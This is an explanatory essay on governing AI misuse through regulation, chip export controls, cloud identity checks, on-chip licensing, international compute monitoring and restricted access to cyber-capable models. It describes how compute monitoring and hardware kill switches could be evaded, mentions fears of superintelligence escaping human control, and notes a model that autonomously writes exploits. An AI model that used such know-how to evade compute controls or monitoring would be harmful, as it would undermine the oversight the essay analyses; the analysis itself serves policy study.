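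Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, along with universities and government institutes. The authorities needed people who understood the models, so the companies' involvement doesn't prove that they shaped the standard to favour themselves. But a start-up that had no part in the drafting must now meet tests that its competitors helped write.

Regulatory capture could produce rules that are too hard on newcomers or too easy on everyone, and the research on AI points more towards the second. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, and the most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors would have little reason to make that argument. The articles covered major AI events, according to the University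 of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, so they show what journalists noticed, not how often companies got their way.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) likewise observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to entry. Ball still opposes a central AI regulator, partly because teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press it to hold back systems that threaten their incomes. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how companies also raise the alarm about capture to defeat rules they dislike. Altman's 2023 proposal could have come from sincere concern or from a wish to keep out competitors, and the proposal alone isn't enough to tell which.

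### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the rules on the size of the developer. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The $10 million compliance cost would be at most 1% of such a company's research budget, and smaller companies would pay nothing. Spending is also easier to define than training compute. Regulators who measure compute have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and companies have an incentive to pick the answers that keep them under the limit.

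Licensing models according to the dangers they display would create a worse incentive than licensing them according to spending, because a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for those dangers. A rule based on spending applies whatever the tests find.

It can also cover risks that don't belong to any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet an employee who plans sabotage, or quietly abolish its own safety procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose safe products can suddenly become risky if internal processes fail. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, however, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

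Regulating companies can still involve licensing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, and describe options ranging from public disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspections required of nuclear plants. The stricter versions would give officials as much power over a company as a model licence would, and possibly more, because the rules could cover its staffing and internal procedures.

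A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They concede that rules for the largest developers would not be enough if smaller companies' models, well behind the frontier, could help many people make biological weapons. Strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. In that situation, they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attack, including with the help of frontier models.

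## Limits on chips and computing power

A government may be able to limit a foreign developer's access to chips, even though its licensing authority has no power over that developer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can cut off everyone else's access. Two people can't use the same computing power at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Computing power is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Very few companies design or make the chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese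 company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

These advantages mostly concern training. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, so Sastry and colleagues expect compute controls to have little effect on small deployments, especially after a developer has published the weights. Outsiders can learn little about the work done in even a large data centre unless its owner monitors customers and reports on them.

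The same properties make compute a source of power. Sastry and colleagues list "allocation" as one use, which means influencing who gets to build AI and what they build. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### How buyers responded to export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Most of the buyers it shut out are companies and universities with ordinary purposes, so few of them count as misusers. But like anyone facing a barrier, they had to choose between accepting the restrictions and trying to get around them, and a lab that wants to build a frontier model has a great deal to gain from getting around them.

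The easiest substitute for restricted chips was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government began requiring a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The licence requirement seems to have sent buyers to the black market. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the US government lifted the H20 restriction.

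In December 2025 the Justice Department announced one of the larger smuggling cases. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and Hsu's company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October, according to the department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Over about seven months, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Epoch counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, about 0.3% of its estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

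Epoch estimates that the smuggled chips in China amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would do the same work), or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one handles. The results were similar, at 530,000 and 700,000, but the range is wide because nobody knows whether investigators have found a tenth of the smuggling or most of it.

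Two earlier estimates, from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are compatible with Epoch AI's. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

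Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly supplied customers who diverted its chips, according to Outlook India's *‘Our Chips Are Being Smuggled’*.

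Even when chips are smuggled past export controls, the controls leave Chinese labs with less compute for their money. Epoch reports that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The threat of punishment probably adds little to this effect. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that selling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law and that the Justice Department has brought only about six cases.

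Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them, because a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Indonesia without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover computing capacity sold as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025 BIS began treating the supply of chips for training Chinese companies' models as a warning sign of possible military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have deliberately left renting open to Chinese companies, because it preserved American companies' market share and let US officials see what Chinese customers were doing. By November 2026, smuggled and rented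 chips probably made up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald.

### The rule on rented chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the rental market. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. That is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

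The rule also covers chips that a data centre has already installed. The operator needs a licence to start renting that much capacity to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Training a model for a Chinese company also requires a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Chip suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

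BIS has a lot of discretion under the rule. It decides applications case by case, and it can impose a licence requirement on a company by telling it that particular chips present an unacceptable risk. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS describes the rule as preventing circumvention of existing limits, while China's Ministry of Commerce calls it an abuse of export controls. The rule closes a gap, but it also extends one government's authority over how companies in other countries use equipment they have already bought.

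The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further by requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide and limiting the number of chips that certain operators could place in each country. The US government never enforced it, and the November rule repealed it.

The new rule leaves a gap inside the United States. Carnegie Endowment points out that BIS has few tools for restricting remote access to data centres there, because a sale to an American company operating in the country is not an export. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese AI companies are already exploring American and European data centres, though industry insiders doubt they will find clusters large enough to train new models.

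### What Chinese labs can still do

The most lasting substitute for American chips would be Chinese ones. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times, and success would suggest that domestic chips can support frontier training. The bigger obstacle is making enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. US controls on chip-making equipment also hold Huawei back, which makes it harder for China to replace the American chips it cannot buy.

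A lab can also get more out of each chip. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that limited compute was one reason Chinese companies focus on efficient models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that in November the Chinese company Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models with two or three trillion. Labs with plenty of chips want efficiency too, so the controls are not the only reason for this work. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the chip controls to Western export controls during the Cold War, which delayed rivals in acquiring technology but did not stop them.

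Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a lab benefit from someone else's compute. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it, as CNAS (2026) explains. The dispute is over distillation without permission. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.AI (also called Zhipu) and Moonshot. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Outsiders would need the American companies' logs and Moonshot's training data to settle the matter.

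Wider distillation could undercut the chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). But distillation replaces only part of what chips provide. Lin reports that Chan told VOA distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, while compute limits affect the large pretraining runs that give a new flagship model its basic abilities. A lab that loses access to both distillation and chips can't easily make up for either loss.

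Reports of the November rule's effect are still mostly forecasts. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but did not. One of Reuters' unnamed sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and thought the rule could push the release into 2027. The rule was only days old by then, so it probably caused little of the original delay. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Some shortages came before the rule; Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers in July.

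The clearest immediate effects are commercial. Bankers are reconsidering loans for Nvidia chips that a Singapore company planned to buy for ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times. Asian data centres have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The rule has hardly affected Chinese companies that only build AI into their products, according to an education-technology founder quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

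Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen soon, but expects China to become less vulnerable to supply restrictions later. If so, the United States is giving up some of its future influence by restricting supply now, because a lab that has moved to Huawei chips no longer needs an American licence.

### Small groups need few chips

Export controls do almost nothing directly to stop a criminal gang or terrorist cell from using an existing model. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The cluster that Mozilla lists for Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, is far below the November rule's threshold, and the rule doesn't apply to a group in, say, France.

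The indirect effect could be larger, because Chinese labs publish many of the best open-weight models. Suppose one lab's models come out three months behind the frontier. If it releases a model every six months, the gap grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If it releases one a year, the gap grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Small groups would then wait longer for each new capability, which would give defenders more time to adapt, but legitimate users of open models would wait longer too. Releases from other developers would shorten the wait.

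### Identity checks at cloud companies

Most developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are well placed to check who uses large amounts of compute. Banks already verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and Sastry and colleagues suggest similar checks for large cloud customers, with reports to a regulator. Outside China, three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) own most of the data centres that can train large models, which makes such a rule practical. If investigators traced a harmful system to one of these companies' servers, the company could also shut it down and identify the customer.

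A provider can do much of the work of monitoring customers' computing use without reading their data. It already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal under which the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total approached a regulatory threshold.

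Software can also be used to infer what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work. Even without evasion, false alarms could be common. If 1% of 10,000 jobs were large training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. About five in six flags would be wrong.

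A customer can also divide the work among several providers so that no single one sees a large total. Providers could prevent this by pooling their records, but then a regulator, or anyone who broke into the pool, could see which companies are building what. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute monitoring can expose commercial secrets and personal information.

These checks work best for large training runs. To catch someone intent on misuse who runs an open model on a few rented chips, a provider would have to verify and monitor even small customers, including universities and small businesses. That person could still buy the chips instead of renting them.

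### Chips that need permission to run

Controls built into a chip could enforce a rule wherever the chip is. In the simplest version, the chip works only while it has a valid operating licence, a digital message that permits it to run for a set time or a set number of operations. The authority that issues licences keeps a secret number, the private key, and the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the chip. The authority signs each licence with the private key, and the chip checks the signature with the public key. Each time the chip requests a licence, it includes a new random number, so an old licence can't be reused. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it receives another.

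Whoever signs the licences can therefore shut down the chips remotely by declining to renew them. If licences last 90 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 45 days and the rest within 90. Weekly licences would work faster in an emergency, but a cyberattack on the signing authority, or a political order to it, could then stop every chip within a week.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more adaptable design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could prove a claim about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules. For example, a developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards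 in place. Foreign customers could then use the model without being able to copy it.

The design leaves open who writes the rules. Petrie and colleagues mention options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states acting together, and requiring several parties to sign would make abuse harder. But the second processor could block the chip from running without regular updates, perhaps every three months, and an update can change the rules. Someone who buys such a chip under one set of rules may later have to accept another. The proposal does allow some workloads to be permitted irrevocably, which would protect those uses from later changes.

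Nobody has built a working version of on-chip metering for this purpose. Time is a harder constraint than space on the chip. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which would add at most 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in all. The millions of chips already in service would keep working without licences.

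Forging a signature by calculation would be impractical, so an attacker would more likely target the signing key or the chip itself. A thief with the key could issue licences to anyone, so the authority would have to guard it like a military secret. The H100 already has counters that could track its use, but they were built for debugging and offer little protection against a hostile owner. A sealed enclosure is better, and tampering with it could wipe the chip's keys or disable the chip, but a well-equipped state might still defeat it. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering evident to inspectors, as seals do in nuclear inspections, instead of trying to make it impossible.

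China and Nvidia have both objected to built-in switches. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in an August blog post that chips shouldn't contain kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. Both objectors have a stake in the matter, since China wants to depend less on foreign chips and Nvidia wants to keep selling them. Their security concern is still reasonable, because a single flaw could affect every chip of the same design.

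Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that each country could inspect it. This would address the fear of a secret back door, but a country that imports the chips would still depend on whoever controls the licences.

### Monitoring every large cluster

The strictest proposals would bring all large collections of AI chips under international supervision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that surpasses people at every mental task. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control, but they also expect a halt to reduce misuse.

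The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would locate existing chips with help from their intelligence agencies. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored data centre. People could still use today's models.

The table shows why a limit on cluster size can enforce a limit on training. Its figures are based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each H100.

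| Cluster | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 750 H100s | 9 hours | 39 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The second row is roughly the amount a Chinese company can rent in one place without a licence under the November rule. It is enough for a run at the treaty's upper limit but far too little for a frontier model.

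*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding on-chip limits, a registry of chips and identity checks on buyers. The goal is to make dangerous training technically infeasible as well as illegal, much as an employer withholds tax before paying a salary. In the decision model, this counts as denial rather than punishment.

A limit on chips would weaken as algorithms improved, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. Barnett says governments might have to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That would give governments considerable power over people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but judge it smaller than the risk on the present course.

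The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that tight control of AI chips would be more intrusive than control of uranium. Supporters of tight controls often compare the two, noting that governments have tracked uranium for decades without becoming dictatorships. Large quantities of uranium are useful for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so whoever controls them tightly has to look into what people and businesses do with them. The blogger, who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

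thedavidsj accepts some export controls and identity checks. The objection is to control so severe that those in charge could use it to make their own power permanent, especially when democracy is already weakening in many places.

The usual reply is that the limits would apply only to large clusters. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would notice the cap. But the exemption protects people who own chips more than people who use AI, since most AI services run in the large data centres that the treaty would monitor. Inspectors might learn only whether a chip was training a model or running one, which would reveal little about individual users. If rival governments didn't trust that method, Barnett expects they would demand either full access to the work or a shutdown of the chips.

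Falling compute needs are a more serious problem for the reply. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 in a year, so the requirement would have to fall about 500-fold before they could train it in a year. That would take five to six years at the slowest rate and about eighteen months at the fastest. After that, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. Even at the slowest rate, a cap of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years.

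Restrictions on research could slow this down, but they would require supervising researchers. They would not help if a dangerous model already existed. Barnett acknowledges that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters able to run it, and says containing the model might be prohibitively difficult. The exemption for small clusters can therefore be expected to last a few years at most, unless the research limits work and nobody trains a dangerous model in the meantime.

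## Access limited to approved users

Limits on chips do little once a dangerous model exists, and its developer still has to decide who can use it. Anthropic faced that decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and write exploits for them without human help. In testing, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

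Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. On 7 April it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Like the November pair, Fable and Mythos were the same model with different safeguards. Fable requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

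OpenAI approved far more people. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. They could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a stronger version, released in May as a limited preview.

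OpenAI has been more cautious with its strongest security model. In November it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" on its own scale of cybersecurity risk and offered it to a limited group of verified customers, and it planned to include everyone approved at that level within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some safeguards on its ordinary models for security professionals. Both companies now give many defenders access to moderately dangerous tools but limit very dangerous ones to a few.

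### What approval does to an attacker

An attacker who wants a restricted model has to deceive the people who vet users, take over someone's approved access, or settle for a weaker model. Each option is harder or less effective than opening an ordinary account. But the restriction also makes each approved account more valuable to steal.

In the earlier worked example, an attack was worth 0.5B − 30 to the attacker with the frontier model and 0.3B − 20 with the open-weight model, where B is the value of success. Access to the frontier model is therefore worth up to 0.2B − 10, which is 90 for an attacker with a B of 500. If the open-weight model improves to a 0.4 chance of success at a cost of 24, the same attacker would pay at most 44 for frontier access. Stolen access is worth most just after a breakthrough, when nobody else offers a similar model and the developer has had little time to test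 its controls.

A handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced its limited release, and had used it regularly in the two weeks since, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It later reported that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns of this kind, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state bulletin.

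Nobody has publicly linked the group to an attack, so the known harm was small, but the incident is still a bad sign for restricted access. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of the access, which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught the group. An intruder planning a crime would have been less likely than this group to talk to a journalist.

Each additional approved user creates another way for outsiders to gain access. If each approved organisation independently had a 1% chance of losing control of its access in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40% with 50 organisations, 70% with 120 and 87% with 200. With thousands of users, a failure would be almost certain, so a scheme as large as OpenAI's depends on noticing abuse and closing accounts quickly. Nobody knows the true risk per organisation, and suppliers add to it.

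### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

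In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Mozilla's result is evidence against his first claim, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but outsiders can't check most of the partners' results until Anthropic publishes those details.

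More is public about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists its totals for 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a check of the company's public ledger of findings, made about three months later for VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws.

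| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months into Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |

Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard, but even the higher count of fixes is only 1.6% of the findings. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, report it and write a fix, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

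Many findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence because maintainers can often reject a false report faster than they can fix a real flaw, and the withdrawn or duplicate findings made up only 9% of the ledger.

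The dashboard's count of fixed flaws rose from 97 to 421 in about fourteen weeks, or roughly 23 a week. Anthropic estimated in May that its scans had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. At 23 a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix them, even if they ignored everything less serious. The true pace may be faster, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and many reports were recent. But open models are only months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so attackers will probably have a comparable model long before volunteer maintainers have fixed all these flaws.

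Organisations that repair their own code patched far more flaws than open-source maintainers did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of Anthropic's findings by the same date. For much everyday security work, staff who can make the repairs seem to matter more than access to the strongest model.

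Models may also help fix software flaws. In November, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company sent developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. Maintainers still have to check each fix, but that should take less time than writing one.

### Who chose the users

Anthropic chose the first 50 or so organisations itself. In late April it planned to add about 70 more, and the White House objected. An unnamed official said that more users would increase the risk of misuse and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model, according to The Next Web. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was one of the agencies using it. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint"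 and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

Each side had an interest in its version. The unauthorised access had become public about a week earlier, which gave the security objection a recent basis, but a government that uses a scarce model also benefits from keeping other users out. Anthropic had commercial reasons to appear able to serve more customers. It was also considering a new funding round, partly to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that capacity was at least a future concern.

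On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. This brought the total to about 200, well above the 120 that the White House had opposed. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell whom it had passed over or whether the government had influenced the list.

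On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a formal role in these choices. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials and using a classified test of cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and can work with officials to select those partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order disclaims mandatory licensing.

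The order has no criteria for selecting trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was in such a conflict, as the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on military uses of Claude.

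On 26 June another company, OpenAI, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who they were. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats the episode as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only.

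The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statements support much of its account. The delay was short and OpenAI agreed to it. But two weeks earlier, the government had applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, leading Anthropic to withdraw both. OpenAI therefore had reason to think refusing a request could harm the company.

### A framework that stayed secret

By 3 August, officials had finished the voluntary framework the order called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they showed it to selected companies the next day and did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that unclassified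 material need not be broadcast to everyone.

The known details of Washington's AI rulebook come from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rulebook covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or what counts as a national security risk. The developer's own employees would have limited access to a model while officials review it.

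Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. If so, it does nothing about the models that misusers are most likely to choose when they are shut out of closed ones. The exemption spares open-weight developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most of these developers were not at the August preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

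Some of the secrecy has a security purpose. A published threshold could reveal to attackers which abilities officials fear most, just as visible protection can reveal a weak site in Powell's model. But publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would reveal little to attackers, and it would let a rejected company see whether officials had followed them.

The White House still had not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it, and apparently remained so in early December.

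The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Audits could reveal weak safeguards, but the accord's controls don't cover how officials help choose a model's first users.

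### A safeguard that users couldn't see

A developer can also restrict access without telling the user. When Fable 5 came out in June, it displayed a notice whenever the weaker Opus 4.8 answered a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. According to the Stimson Center, it displayed no notice when a request triggered the safeguard against distillation. DeepLearning.AI instead linked the degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

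Hiding the safeguard could make it work better against copying. If people collecting answers to train a rival model see a notice, they learn that Anthropic has detected them and can change tactics or move to another company's model. Without a notice, they may keep collecting inferior answers. The safeguard then works like the hidden safe in Shavell's comparison, which reduces what a thief can take without leading the thief to rob a neighbor instead.

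Fable's hidden distillation safeguard harmed honest users, because researchers who tested Fable or used it to build a model couldn't tell which answers came from a weaker system. AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users and hampering open-source research. On 11 June, two days after the release, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible.

The safeguard could hinder both misusers and competitors, and it is unclear from the episode which effect mattered more to Anthropic. The company alone decided whom the safeguard affected. After the reversal, users could again notice the restriction and complain or go elsewhere, but they still did not get the stronger model's answers.

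### Restriction and repair

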